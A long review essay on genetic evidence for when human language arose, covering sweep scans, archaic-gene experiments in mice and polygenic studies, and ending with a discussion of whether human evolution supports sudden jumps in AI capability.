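An advantage that large should leave an obvious trace. Racimo, Kuhlwilm and Slatkin (2014), in *A Test for Ancient Selective Sweeps*, cite a rule that a sweep reduces variation across roughly 0.1 × *s*/*r* letters of DNA, where *s* is the mutation's advantage and *r* is the chance per generation that chromosomes exchange segments between two neighbouring letters. With *r* at about one in 100 million, an advantage of 5 per cent would reduce variation across roughly 500,000 letters. Population splits therefore don't rule out a mutation 50,000 years ago, but it would have to be of a kind that geneticists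 should find easy to detect.

### The argument for language by 135,000 years ago

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, treat the first split between human populations as a firmer limit on when the capacity for language arose. They argue that if it had arisen after that split, some populations today would lack language or communicate in a fundamentally different way. No such population exists, so they conclude that the capacity was present before the Khoe-San lineage separated from other humans. They used 15 genetic studies to date that separation to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

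The date of 135,000 years ago is uncertain because the studies behind it disagree. It is the midpoint between the median upper limit (162,000 years) and the median lower limit (108,000 years) of the nine studies that used whole genomes. One of the nine puts the split at 120,000 to 100,000 years ago and another at 210,000 to 176,000, and taking the median doesn't show which is right. The team also wants to know the latest time by which language must have been possible. For that purpose, the most recent date the evidence allows, which is nearer 100,000 years ago, is a safer figure than the midpoint.

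The split may also be much older. Jakobsson and colleagues used ancient southern African genomes to date it to between 310,000 and 240,000 years ago, a range that includes the 300,000-year estimate Miyagawa and colleagues dismiss as clearly implausible. Ancient genomes have an advantage because recent mixing with people from further north makes living Khoe-San look more closely related to everyone else than their ancestors were.

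The assumption that a universal trait must be older than the first population split is a bigger problem. A very useful allele could have spread between populations after they had partly separated, which would also produce the pattern Miyagawa and colleagues observe, in which no population lacks language. Their argument is stronger if language depended on many genetic changes with slight effects, because each would have had to cross between populations and then spread slowly. It is weakest if language depended on a single mutation with a large benefit, the version of the hypothesis that most needs testing.

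Newer models of human origins make "before the first split" even harder to define. In Ragsdale and colleagues' model, people descend from groups in Africa that were partly separate but stayed in contact for hundreds of thousands of years. Bergström and colleagues also found hints that a small part of the genetic differences among living people goes back more than 300,000 or even 500,000 years. A mutation could have arisen in one ancestral group and spread to the others long after they had begun to differ. On this view, the Khoe-San split was a drop in contact between groups that had never been one uniform population, so it sets only a rough limit on when a shared trait arose.

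Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered modern behaviour, because symbolic objects became routine about 100,000 years ago, some 35,000 years after their date for the split. But that date is only a minimum age for the capacity for language, so the gap could be several times as long. The beads from Bizmoune are older than 135,000 years. The genetic dates fit Dediu and Levinson's view that language is half a million years old as well as they fit the idea that language was the trigger.

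### Catalogues of what is unique to living people

Another approach is to list every known difference. *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins* (Kuhlwilm and Boeckx, 2019) compares thousands of living people with two Neanderthals and one Denisovan. It lists 12,027 positions at which all the living people had the derived allele and all three ancient individuals had the ancestral one. Only 42 of these changes, in 36 genes, alter an amino acid. Another 1,952 are in stretches of DNA that probably control genes.

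An earlier list of the same kind had 31,389 changes. The number fell mainly because geneticists had sequenced more people and found ancestral alleles in some of them. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx expected this to continue, so they also listed changes that at least 90 per cent of people share. This broader list has 136,435 positions, with 647 amino-acid changes in 571 genes.

The looser threshold includes changes that can't have been necessary for language. As *Temporal mapping of derived high-frequency gene variants* (2022) points out, a variant can reach 90 per cent worldwide and still be less common in particular populations. The regulatory difference in FOXP2 that Maricic and colleagues proposed is one example. Many San people lack the derived allele and speak perfectly well.

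Sequencing more Neanderthals can also shorten the list. *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* (2022) examined genes that help cells divide. For five of them, it found no good evidence of the modern amino-acid changes in data from seven to ten Neanderthals and Denisovans. But some Neanderthals had a version of another gene, KNL1, that resembled the modern one. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx had included this gene, under its older name CASC5, among the 36 with fixed changes.

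Zeberg, Jakobsson and Pääbo (2024), in *The genetic changes that shaped Neandertals, Denisovans, and modern humans*, predict that very few genetic differences, if any, separate all modern humans from all Neanderthals and Denisovans. They see modern humans as having a combination of genetic features, perhaps none of them shared by everyone. This is a change of emphasis for Pääbo, whose laboratory had proposed FOXP2 as a candidate. If the prediction is right, no single mutation can be both essential to language and unique to our species. For now, though, most of the 42 amino-acid changes remain candidates, along with thousands of changes outside the protein-coding parts of genes.

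The catalogue is also incomplete, because Kuhlwilm and Boeckx left out larger changes, such as duplicated or deleted stretches, and nobody could yet read some regions of the genome reliably. An allele can become universal by chance and have no effect, so geneticists have to look for sweeps to find out which changes natural selection favoured.

### Searching for a sweep near 50,000 years ago

Mallick and colleagues tested the idea that one or a few changes in brain genes swept through our species shortly before 50,000 years ago. They first looked for regions of the genome where the Khoe-San are unusually similar to other living people, but all living people differ sharply from Neanderthals and Denisovans. A sweep in the ancestors of everyone alive should produce this pattern. No region stood out strongly. They then examined the 38 highest-scoring regions to see how long ago people's copies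 of each last shared an ancestor.

Bergström and colleagues estimated these ages by comparing the two copies of a chromosome that each person carries. The longer ago the copies shared an ancestor, the more mutations separate them. At the mutation rate they used, copies that last shared an ancestor 100,000 years ago should differ at about one letter in 12,000. The average in people from sub-Saharan Africa is about one in 1,000, so a recently swept region should stand out as unusually uniform.

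If a sweep had happened at Klein's date, almost every pair of copies should share an ancestor within the last 100,000 years. None of the 38 regions came close. The team then repeated the estimate across the whole genome, and the highest proportion was 68 per cent of pairs.

This is the most direct test of Klein's hypothesis so far, and the result counts heavily against it. The estimates for any one region are rough, so even a real sweep might not score 100 per cent. The team warned that their first scan could miss some sweeps and that they had to leave out parts of the genome where the data were poor. But a mutation that spread to everyone in time to set off a change 50,000 years ago would have needed a large advantage, and it should have left a uniform stretch hundreds of thousands of letters long. Such a stretch would be hard to miss unless it was in one of the excluded parts.

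### Searching for older sweeps

Berwick and Chomsky now place the origin of the core of language 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. A mutation from that period is harder to detect than a later one because its traces have had longer to fade. Since 2014, three teams have used Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes to find what remains of these older selective sweeps.

Racimo and colleagues began with changes that living people share and the Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes lack. They examined the DNA around each change in 200 chromosomes from the Yoruba and the Luhya of Kenya. Their most useful measure for old sweeps was whether the most common haplotype near the change matched the Neanderthal's DNA. If a sweep happened soon after the human and Neanderthal lineages split, the haplotype that spread had little time to collect new mutations beforehand. Mutations since the sweep have appeared on different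 copies, so the most common version still looks much like the ancestral one. After a recent sweep, the most common version includes all the mutations that the haplotype had collected before it spread.

The team simulated many histories with and without a sweep and compared them with the real data. They found 31 genes with at least one change for which the data were more than ten times as probable with a sweep as without one. The strongest candidate was HIPK1, which is involved in the stress response and eye development. Another, STX1A, helps neurons release chemical signals.

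Chance could account for many of the 31. The team tested about 500 changes that might affect a gene, and in their simulations slightly under 5 per cent of changes not under selection passed the same threshold. That could produce as many as 25 false positives. The team found no significant difference in signs of selection between changes that alter an amino acid and silent ones, although we would expect a difference if sweeps had often favoured new proteins. Changes at the boundaries where cells cut and join a gene's message did show somewhat stronger signs of selection.

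The dates are even less certain. One dataset puts the end of the HIPK1 sweep at about 5,100 generations ago, and the other at about 11,900. With 29-year generations, those are about 148,000 and 344,000 years ago. Still, the most recent best estimate for any of the 31 genes in either dataset is about 82,000 years ago.

Peyrégne, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting ancient positive selection in humans using extended lineage sorting*, searched the whole genome without choosing particular changes beforehand. In most places, some living people's DNA is more closely related to a Neanderthal's than to other living people's, because both groups inherited a mixture of old variants from their common ancestors. In perhaps a tenth of the genome, all the living people sampled are more closely related to one another than to the Neanderthal. Chance can produce such regions, but they are usually short,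 because chromosomes have time to exchange segments before one version takes over. In a strong selective sweep, one version takes over faster, which leaves a longer region.

The team used 370 chromosomes from Yoruba and Luhya people and kept only regions long enough to make false positives rare. At the average rate of exchange between chromosomes, the minimum length is about 25,000 letters. The rate varies along the genome, so the team used two maps of it. They found 81 regions with both maps and 314 with at least one, not including the X chromosome.

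The link to the brain is weak. Genes in or near the 314 regions were about twice as likely as expected to be most active in the brain, but the same was true of the heart, and neither result was significant once the team allowed for gene length and the number of tests. The regions include ROBO2 and SLIT2, which guide growing nerve fibres, and other researchers have linked ROBO2 to vocabulary growth. But we would expect some of several hundred regions to contain genes with a plausible connection to language. Only in the larger set did the regions overlap gene-controlling DNA more often than expected by chance.

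The team also checked whether people had lost any of the favoured changes through interbreeding. All the Africans in the sample shared 963 changes in the 314 regions, but 240 of these were missing from some people elsewhere, who had apparently inherited the ancestral allele from Neanderthals. This is about the same proportion as in the rest of the genome. If one of those 240 changes had been essential to language, selection should have removed the Neanderthal version.

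In *An ancestral recombination graph of human, Neanderthal, and Denisovan genomes* (2021), Schaefer, Shapiro and Green reconstructed family trees for positions across the genome, using 279 living people, two Neanderthals and a Denisovan. In only about 7 per cent of the genome, no living person had a version that groups with a Neanderthal's or Denisovan's. The figure fell to 1.5 per cent when the team also required a new mutation there shared by all or nearly all living people. A universal change of the kind the hypothesis requires should be somewhere in this 1.5 per cent, unless the stretch around it is too short for the method to detect.

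Many of the genes in these regions are involved in the growth of neurons and the connections between them. This fits a late change in the brain, but the steady removal of harmful mutations from important genes could also make those genes look uniquely human, even if they had gained nothing new. Schaefer and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The team also estimated when changes had appeared in pairs of genes that work together. They found one cluster about 600,000 years ago, close to the split from the Neanderthals, and another about 200,000 years ago, within the period that Berwick and Chomsky now favour. These dates are approximate, because the team placed each mutation at the middle of the branch on which it occurred and assumed that mutations had accumulated at a steady rate since the split from chimpanzees. Even if the dates are right,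 a cluster of many changes supports a gradual or staged history better than a single decisive mutation.

The methods differ in how far back they can detect a sweep. The figures in the first three rows below apply to sweeps with a reasonably strong advantage.

| Search | Approximate limit | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Mallick and colleagues, comparing the Khoe-San with other people | 150,000 years, with little power beyond 200,000 | No strong ones |
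| Racimo and colleagues | 300,000 years, with little power by 400,000 | 31 genes |
| Peyrégne and colleagues | 600,000 years | 81 regions, or 314 with a looser rule |
| Schaefer and colleagues | Back to the split from Neanderthals, but not tested on simulated sweeps | A ranking of mutations, not a list of sweeps |

The method used by Peyrégne and colleagues can detect the oldest sweeps because its signal becomes clearer with time. Mutations that living people have gained since a sweep help distinguish their genomes from the Neanderthal's, whereas the same mutations obscure the signal that most other methods use. In simulations of a sweep with a 0.5 per cent advantage, the method detected about two-thirds of the favoured mutations at the length the researchers required. It could not distinguish an advantage below 0.1 per cent from chance.

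A single mutation 300,000 to 200,000 years ago remains possible, and these searches have found dozens of places in the genome where it might be, but they can't show which, if any, has to do with language. The Racimo and Peyrégne scans sampled only Yoruba and Luhya people, so some of the changes they count as universal may be missing among the Khoe-San.

### Changes that leave no clear sweep

All these searches work best on a new mutation that spreads from one chromosome. Suppose instead that an allele had existed for 300,000 years with little effect, and was on 2,000 of a population's 20,000 chromosomes when it became useful. Even if selection then carried it to fixation within 10,000 years, people would keep much of the variety in the surrounding DNA, and their copies of the allele would still trace back to a common ancestor about 300,000 years ago. A scan based on the age of that ancestor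 would miss the recent change.

Later mixing between populations can also hide a sweep. *Admixture has obscured signals of historical hard sweeps in humans* (2022) identified 57 candidate sweeps using ancient Eurasian genomes. Mixing is less likely to hide a sweep that reached everyone, because if both populations have only the favoured haplotype, mixing them doesn't bring back the haplotypes it replaced. Interbreeding with Neanderthals could bring those back, but it affected Africans much less.

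Selection on many genes at once is the hardest to detect. Suppose that 1,000 variants each make a child very slightly better at learning words, with equal effects, and that each has a frequency of 50 per cent. If selection raises every frequency to 55 per cent, the average inherited ability rises by about 4.5 standard deviations, enough to put the typical person above practically everyone in the earlier population. Yet none of the variants is new or fixed, and none would appear in a catalogue of differences from Neanderthals or in a list of sweeps.

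Mallick and colleagues accept that selection of this sort could have contributed to the changes in behaviour after 50,000 years ago. But they argue that the main cause would have been new ways of living or new environments, to which selection was a response. This is reasonable, since so many variants can shift together only if something makes the same ability more valuable to many people. However, their scans don't test this argument, and such a large genetic response could then have changed how people lived.

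## Other candidate genes and the case for many small changes

A genome scan can suggest that natural selection favoured a change, but it can't show what the change does. To find out, researchers put the modern human version of a gene into mice, or the archaic version into human cells, and look for differences. *The effect of human-specific genetic variants on neuronal spinogenesis* (Rosas, Szombathy and Szigeti, 2026) points out that they have done this for only a small number of the genes that changed. Since FOXP2, three genes have become prominent candidates: NOVA1, TKTL1 and ADSL. In each, nearly all living people have an amino acid that Neanderthals lacked.

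### NOVA1 and the calls of mice

The NOVA1 protein attaches to RNA in neurons and influences splicing, in which a cell cuts up a gene's message and joins the pieces it will use. At position 197, modern humans have valine, while Neanderthals, Denisovans and most other mammals have isoleucine. Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, found the valine in all but six of 650,058 human sequences. (Tajima's D is named after a different Tajima.)

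The team bred mice with the human amino acid. The mice grew normally, and the altered protein bound to RNA as strongly as the ordinary one. Splicing changed at 720 sites, though less than when other researchers had removed the gene. The affected genes included four of the 22 that geneticists have linked to vocal behaviour, whereas random draws of genes included fewer than one on average.

The researchers then recorded the ultrasonic calls of seven-day-old pups left alone for five minutes, 41 with two copies of the human version and 40 ordinary ones. The first group made 63 calls a minute and the second 78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But pups with the human version made quieter simple calls, and some types of call with sudden jumps in pitch made up a smaller share of their calls. A larger share of their calls with jumps reached the higher of two pitch ranges.

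The team also compared 13 adult males of each kind as they courted a female. Again the number of calls was similar, at 166 a minute with the human version and 145 without it. The males with the human version made their longer simple calls at a lower pitch. Their pitch also varied more within complex calls that went above 100 kilohertz, though only about 8.5 per cent of all calls went that high.

Other mice may not notice the difference. When the team put mothers between two loudspeakers, each playing recordings of one kind of pup, the mothers showed no preference.

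The experiment is evidence that the human amino acid affects how a mouse brain controls the voice, but it doesn't show that the change helps an animal learn a new sound, give it a meaning or combine it with another. Mice don't have to learn the calls in this experiment, and NOVA1 is most abundant in the midbrain, which helps control unlearned calls in both mice and primates.

Tajima and colleagues cite a patient with only one copy of NOVA1 who was late to develop language, but who was also hyperactive and had learning difficulties. As with FOXP2, the effects of damage to the gene can't show what the modern change in it added. It would be more useful to know how people with the archaic version speak, but the six sequences are anonymous. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, call the link to spoken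 language speculative because this information is missing.

An earlier experiment tested archaic NOVA1 in organoids, tiny clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Scientific American reports that these organoids grew into a popcorn shape instead of a sphere, and that their neurons began firing earlier. However, another team that made the same change in different stem cells did not find these effects.

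Tajima and colleagues also looked for signs of selection. One test gave p = 0.046, which they call only suggestive because they had tried several tests. Another gave an estimated selection coefficient of 0.00082 (p = 0.019), an advantage of less than a tenth of 1 per cent. An allele with an advantage that small would normally need hundreds of thousands of years to become universal. If the estimate is right, the NOVA1 variant helped its carriers slightly over a very long time, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden transformation.

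### TKTL1 and the number of neurons

TKTL1 may affect how many neurons the brain makes. Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported in *Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex of modern humans* (2022) that the modern human protein, which has arginine where the Neanderthal one has lysine, increases the number of basal radial glia. These cells produce many of the neurons in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

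The team made the developing brains of mice and ferrets produce large amounts of either the modern or the Neanderthal protein, and only the modern one increased the number of these cells. *Modern humans generate more brain neurons than Neandertals*, an account from Pinson's institute, MPI-CBG, adds that the mouse embryos also had more neurons. When the researchers put the Neanderthal amino acid into human organoids, they got fewer basal radial glia and fewer neurons. TKTL1 is most active in the frontal lobe of the fetal brain, so the team inferred that modern humans have more neurons there than Neanderthals did. Wieland Huttner, who supervised the work, thought it "tempting to speculate" that this had improved human thinking.

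Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023), in *Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, showed that some living people carry the supposedly Neanderthal version of TKTL1, and disputed that it explained any difference between brains. Tajima and colleagues estimate that between 0.03 and 0.2 per cent of people have this version, which would be at least two million people if that holds worldwide.

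Pinson, Maricic and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Comment on "Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex"*, answered that they already knew about these carriers, who have no obvious symptoms. They stood by the effect on the developing brain but said its consequences for the adult brain were "another question". That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it makes TKTL1 much less interesting as a cause of modern behaviour.

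Molz and colleagues looked for those consequences in the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British adults. They found 62 carriers of the archaic version. Sixteen were men, who have no modern copy to compensate because the gene is on the X chromosome and men have only one.

In brain scans of five unrelated carriers, four of them men, the area and thickness of the frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people without the archaic version. The team also compared the education of 30 carriers with that of 600 similar people. Four of the nine male carriers had a college or university degree.

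Five scans can rule out only a large effect. They also measure the size of the frontal lobe, not the number of neurons in it, and Pinson's team had started from the fact that Neanderthal brains were about as big as ours. People who volunteer for medical research aren't typical either. Even with these limitations, the evidence counts against the idea that modern TKTL1 made language possible, because men without it can evidently pass university exams. The modern version might still have given an advantage too small to detect in so few people.

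Molz and colleagues also checked 37 amino-acid changes that Kuhlwilm and Boeckx had listed as fixed in modern humans. At 17 of them, at least one person in the UK Biobank had the archaic version.

### ADSL and thirsty mice

Of the three changes, the one in ADSL comes closest to being universal in modern humans. ADSL is an enzyme that helps cells make purines, which they need for DNA and for storing energy. *Homo sapiens* has valine at position 429, while Neanderthals, Denisovans and all other primates have alanine, according to *Reduced purine biosynthesis in humans after their divergence from Neandertals*. In *The activity and expression of adenylosuccinate lyase were reduced*, Ju, Lee and colleagues (2025) found no one with the older version among 821,979 people in one database, and a single case among 1.6 million genomes in another.

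The modern enzyme is less stable, so the substances it should process build up. Researchers gave mice the human amino acid and reversed a neighbouring change found only in rodents. One of the substances was about twice as concentrated in the brains of these mice as in those of ordinary mice. To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers housed both kinds of mice together in cages with a water dispenser in each corner. Over 12 days, they cut access to water from 12 hours a night to three, and used a sound and lights to signal when the water came on.

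Females with the human version got to the water sooner. When water was available for three hours, they made 1.8 times as many of the first five visits as ordinary females. After the team restricted water to one corner, the females with the human version made 2.8 times as many of the first 20. Males showed no difference.

Nobody knows why the females were quicker. They had learned to use the dispensers no faster than the others, and they were no stronger and no more dominant in a separate test. They may have been thirstier, or more alert to the signal. Ju and colleagues say the result can't be translated directly into human behaviour. It has even less to do with language than NOVA1's effect on calls does.

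The other evidence on ADSL doesn't suggest that the change made people cleverer. Severe ADSL deficiency causes intellectual disability and impairs speech, and the modern version shifts the enzyme in the same direction, though much less. Ju and colleagues also found that genetic variants that raise the level of one of the unprocessed substances in the fluid around the brain tend to go with slightly lower intelligence scores, though the correlation is weak (−0.13) and may not be causal. If natural selection did favour the change, the benefit may have been something other than intelligence, perhaps in another organ.

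Some evidence suggests that it did. ADSL lies in one of the regions that Peyrégne and colleagues identified as a possible old sweep. Later, a second group of variants that makes cells produce less of the enzyme also became common. Tajima's D is strongly negative near these variants in each major population separately, so the signal can't come from mixing populations, which explained the one at FOXP2. But the estimated advantage is only 0.16 to 0.18 per cent, and up to 3 per cent of people have no copy of the variant that marks this second change, so the change can't be necessary for language.

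Ju and colleagues suggest that a human genetic change may have little effect in a mouse because it works only together with other human changes, and they recommend testing several at once. This is a good reason not to dismiss a gene after one disappointing experiment, and also a reason to doubt that any one of these changes was enough by itself.

### What association studies find

If no single gene explains language, many genes with small effects might. Geneticists look for them with genome-wide association studies, which measure a large number of common variants in thousands of people. For each variant, they test whether people with more copies of an allele tend to score higher on a trait. A million tests at the usual threshold of one in 20 would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers normally require a p-value below 5 in 100 million.

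They can then combine the results into a polygenic score:

score = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + β₃*x*₃ + …

Here *x* is the number of copies of an allele a person has (0, 1 or 2), and β is the allele's estimated effect. The score can include thousands of variants too weak to pass the threshold individually.

Language is highly polygenic, meaning that very many variants influence it. In the study of reading and language skills described earlier, only one place in the genome passed the significance threshold. Yet Fisher reports that common variants together accounted for 13 per cent of the differences in how well people repeated made-up words, and almost 26 per cent of the differences in how well they read them. So most of this influence must come from variants whose individual effects were too small to detect even with thousands of participants.

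The much larger dyslexia study gives an idea of how specific these influences are. Fisher describes the genetics of dyslexia as overlapping 70 to 75 per cent with those of reading and spelling tests, but only 19 per cent with those of non-verbal intelligence. A polygenic score from the study explained up to 6 per cent of the variation in reading skill in other samples, which makes it useful for comparing groups but of little use for assessing any one person.

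Reading is only a few thousand years old, so these variants can't have spread through our species by helping people read. They presumably affect older abilities that reading depends on, such as telling speech sounds apart.

Musical rhythm, which may share some of those abilities, has a similar pattern. In 2022 Maria Niarchou and colleagues compared the genomes of 606,825 people with their answers about whether they could clap in time with a beat, and found 69 places in the genome linked to the answer. In 2025 Gökberk Alagöz and colleagues found 16 places associated with both poor rhythm and dyslexia.

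These studies alone don't show that language evolved through many small changes, because they can't detect a change that everyone shares, such as the two human changes in FOXP2. One mutation could have made language possible and become universal, after which thousands of other variants made some people slightly better at it than others.

### Fast-changing regions and sentence repetition

In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) tried to connect differences in language ability among living people with the origin of language. They reasoned that if language evolved mainly in one period, the parts of the genome that changed then should have an unusually large influence on language today.

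The researchers studied 350 children who had taken 17 tests of language and thinking between kindergarten and fourth grade. From the results they estimated seven underlying abilities. They used the first, which depended mostly on how well children repeated sentences, as a measure of general language ability. They then divided a polygenic score for cognitive performance, taken from a much larger study, according to when different parts of the genome had changed.

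Human ancestor quickly evolved regions, or HAQERs, are parts of the genome that changed unusually fast after our ancestors split from the chimpanzee line but before they split from the Neanderthals. They make up less than 0.1 per cent of the genome, and most of them don't code for proteins. Some 300,000 variants from elsewhere in the genome explained 3.7 per cent of the variation in sentence repetition. Adding 1,763 variants from HAQERs raised this to 7.7 per cent. On average, each HAQER variant therefore explained 188 times as much of the variation as one from elsewhere.

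If this is right, it counts against a late origin. The method could have detected regions where modern humans differ from Neanderthals, but the strongest result came from regions that changed before the two lineages separated.

The 4-point gain is very uncertain, though, because with only 350 children the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. The team also tested five groups of regions against seven abilities. This was the strongest of the 35 results, so it is likely to be an overestimate, even though it survived correction for the number of tests. The effect was much smaller in larger samples. The last three percentages in the table are rough conversions from the published p-values and sample sizes.

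| Sample | Ability | People | Variation explained by HAQERs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original children | Repeating sentences | 350 | 4% |
| SPARK, a study of autistic people and their families | Verbal IQ | 620 | 0.8% |
| ABCD, a study of American children | Remembering spoken words | 5,625 | 0.07% |
| UK Biobank | Repeating strings of numbers | 84,433 | 0.01% |

Casten and colleagues attribute the drop to the briefer tests in the larger samples. In the UK Biobank they also had to use a weaker score, based on word reading, because the original score had been developed partly from the same participants. Both explanations are reasonable, and all three results are in the same direction. But the explanations seem unlikely to account for all of a more than hundredfold drop.

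The score also may not measure language specifically, because it comes from a study of general cognitive performance and education. Casten and colleagues argue that HAQERs affect language in particular, since HAQERs had no significant association with non-verbal intelligence. But the estimated effect was 0.06 for non-verbal intelligence and 0.18 for sentence repetition, and with so few children, the difference could be chance (p is about 0.07 if the estimates are independent). The difference could also be chance in the UK Biobank comparison, where the estimates were 0.01 for verbal memory and 0.005 for non-verbal reasoning, and the second came from less than a third as many people.

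A polygenic score may also partly reflect schooling if families of different ancestry differ in both schooling and allele frequencies. The team partly guarded against this by comparing HAQERs with control regions of similar size and composition, which should be affected in much the same way.

Some of the team's other evidence doesn't depend on the score. In more than 2,000 genomes from SPARK, they counted rare mutations in or near HAQERs that restored the version shared by the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees. People with more of these mutations were more likely to have a developmental language disorder and had reached language milestones later, but they had not learned to walk later and were no more likely to have an intellectual disability. This is better evidence for an effect on language in particular. It also tests the human changes more directly, because it compares people who have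 them with people who have lost a few.

The researchers also found that HAQERs had gained places where proteins of the FOXP2 family can attach. FOXP2 might have become more important for speech because the DNA it acts on changed, even without a change in the protein.

The Neanderthal result is the most striking but the least certain. Casten and colleagues compared the scores of eight Neanderthals and two Denisovans with those of ancient and living *Homo sapiens*. On the HAQER part of the score, the archaic people averaged 0.91 standard deviations above the reference level, which suggests they had more of the variants linked to good language ability. But on the rest of the score, they were about three standard deviations below it.

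Taken literally, the two numbers describe people with excellent language and extremely poor general cognition. Both come from the same method, so it would be wrong to believe the first and ignore the second. Polygenic scores work badly in living populations other than the one they came from, and Neanderthals are much more distantly related to the people this score came from than any living population is. Casten and colleagues advise caution for this reason. They found no such differences in the control regions, so HAQERs may be unusual in some way, but not necessarily in their effect on language.

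In 3,244 ancient people from western Eurasia, the HAQER score stayed level for almost 20,000 years. This needs explaining if these variants improve language, because we might expect natural selection to have made the helpful ones universal long ago. The team suggests that the same variants make babies' heads larger and births more dangerous, which would cancel out the benefit. They found a link with birth complications in the ABCD sample, though they warn that their procedure may have exaggerated its strength. HAQERs may also vary so much simply because they mutate often.

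Even if all these associations are real, the study doesn't establish when language began. The variants in the score still differ between living people, all of whom belong to populations with full language. HAQERs could have given our ancestors better control of the voice or a better memory for sounds a million years ago, and a later change could still have added Merge.

### If the changes were many, regulatory and mostly old

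The timing of the splits between lineages also suggests that most of the relevant changes are old. About six million years have passed since our lineage split from the chimpanzee line, and roughly nine-tenths of that time came before the split from the Neanderthals. If language depended on hundreds of changes that accumulated at a steady rate, about nine in ten would be older than our species. The rate need not have been steady, but anyone who thinks most of the changes came late has to explain why they were concentrated in the last tenth of that time.

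Many of them are probably regulatory. So few amino-acid changes are fixed in modern humans that changes outside the protein-coding regions may matter just as much, according to *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development*. The review *Cis-regulatory landscapes in the evolution and development of the mammalian skull* describes an experiment that tested such changes in three kinds of cell. Of the DNA sequences that were active, 23 per cent worked differently in their modern and archaic versions. Those that increased a gene's activity were often near genes connected with the vocal apparatus, the face and the brain. The experiment was done on cells in a dish, so it can't show whether any of these differences altered speech.

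Some regulatory changes are late. Mozzi, Forni and colleagues (2016), in *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language*, examined ten genes that researchers had linked to language disorders or dyslexia. In four, including FOXP2, they found variants outside the coding regions that seemed to have spread through selection after the split from the Neanderthals. They suggest that many such changes, each with a subtle effect, might together account for language.

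Mozzi and colleagues' evidence for that is thin. One of their two main tests looks for variants that are much more common in some populations than in others, but a variant that some populations largely lack can't explain why all of them have language. They also chose their genes largely from the kind of small early study whose results have often not held up. They are careful about what signs of selection mean, and note that they found some in dyslexia genes in gorillas, which can't read, so such signs needn't reflect selection for reading.

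A late genetic cause could still have mattered if it was one of many. People might have had almost everything that language requires by 200,000 years ago. A later shift in the frequency of many common variants might then have made children slightly quicker to learn it. Scans for selective sweeps miss shifts of this kind.

Even a slight improvement in copying could have had large effects. In Henrich's model of cultural learning, a difficult skill with α/β = 7 survives only if at least 616 people learn from one another. If a small genetic change made copying a little more accurate and lowered α/β to 6.5, 374 people would be enough. A group of 500 that had been losing the skill would begin to improve it, and over many generations its tools might change a great deal. But the group would also have begun to improve without any genetic change if it had grown to 650 people or met its neighbours more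 often.

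## The human case as an analogy for sudden jumps in AI capability

People who treat human evolution as evidence about AI usually compare humans with chimpanzees rather than with earlier humans. Their argument goes:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design.
2. Humans are vastly more capable than chimpanzees.
3. So small changes in the design of a mind can produce vast gains in capability.
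4. Developers keep changing the design of AI systems, so AI capability may jump too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than 20 years, made this argument in a written debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. He said human evolution shows that there are places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". In his view, natural selection added fairly few genes to those that already made a good ape. The resulting brain had been selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting neighbours, but it could also handle nuclear physics, which no ancestor had needed.

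Yudkowsky thinks AI could go through a discontinuity, a gain in capability much larger than one would expect from the preceding trend. Christiano thinks weaker AI systems will transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. But he considers the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his view.

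### Chimpanzees, earlier humans and the genetic evidence

Comparing humans with chimpanzees is a poor test of what a small design change can do, because so much else has changed in the about six million years, or more than 200,000 generations, since the two lines split. Human brains tripled in size, and bodies, diets, childhoods and social life changed too. If the extra brain tissue explains most of the gap in capability, the lesson for AI is about size, not design. Developers have already tripled the size of their models many times, so we can observe the effect directly.

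The late-mutation hypothesis would provide a much cleaner comparison. If people with modern-sized brains had lacked language until one mutation gave it to them, that would be close to a controlled experiment in changing a mind's design. Genetic studies weaken this comparison, because the evidence for a recent sweep at FOXP2 has not held up and genome-wide scans found no sweep at Klein's date. An older decisive mutation is still possible, but nobody has identified one, so we can't use it as evidence about AI.

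The chimpanzee comparison still holds, because nobody doubts the gap in capability and Yudkowsky's argument never depended on a single mutation. It depends only on the number of genetic changes being fairly small, but it is hard to say what would count as small. Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, and our lineage has been separate from that of chimpanzees for about 1 per cent of that time. The human change was quick by this standard, but hundreds of genetic changes over 200,000 generations would look like a long engineering project by other standards. There is also no good reason to convert evolutionary time into research time by taking 1 per cent of the 70 years since AI research got its name, which would be about eight months.

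### Similar brains and the work between them

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has disputed the inference that similar designs make improvement easy. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) discusses a related argument that AI should pass from the level of the least intelligent humans to that of the most intelligent almost at once, since their brains are nearly identical.

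She asks the reader to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, some of which reach hundreds of miles per hour while others barely crawl. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, and an afternoon's repair would make it fast because nearly all the design work has already been done. Someone building a car from scratch might wrongly conclude from these cars that once their own car crawls, it will soon be racing, even though it has had no such design work. The KE family illustrates the same point, since changing one letter of DNA can damage speech, but this does not show how much evolution it took to build speech.

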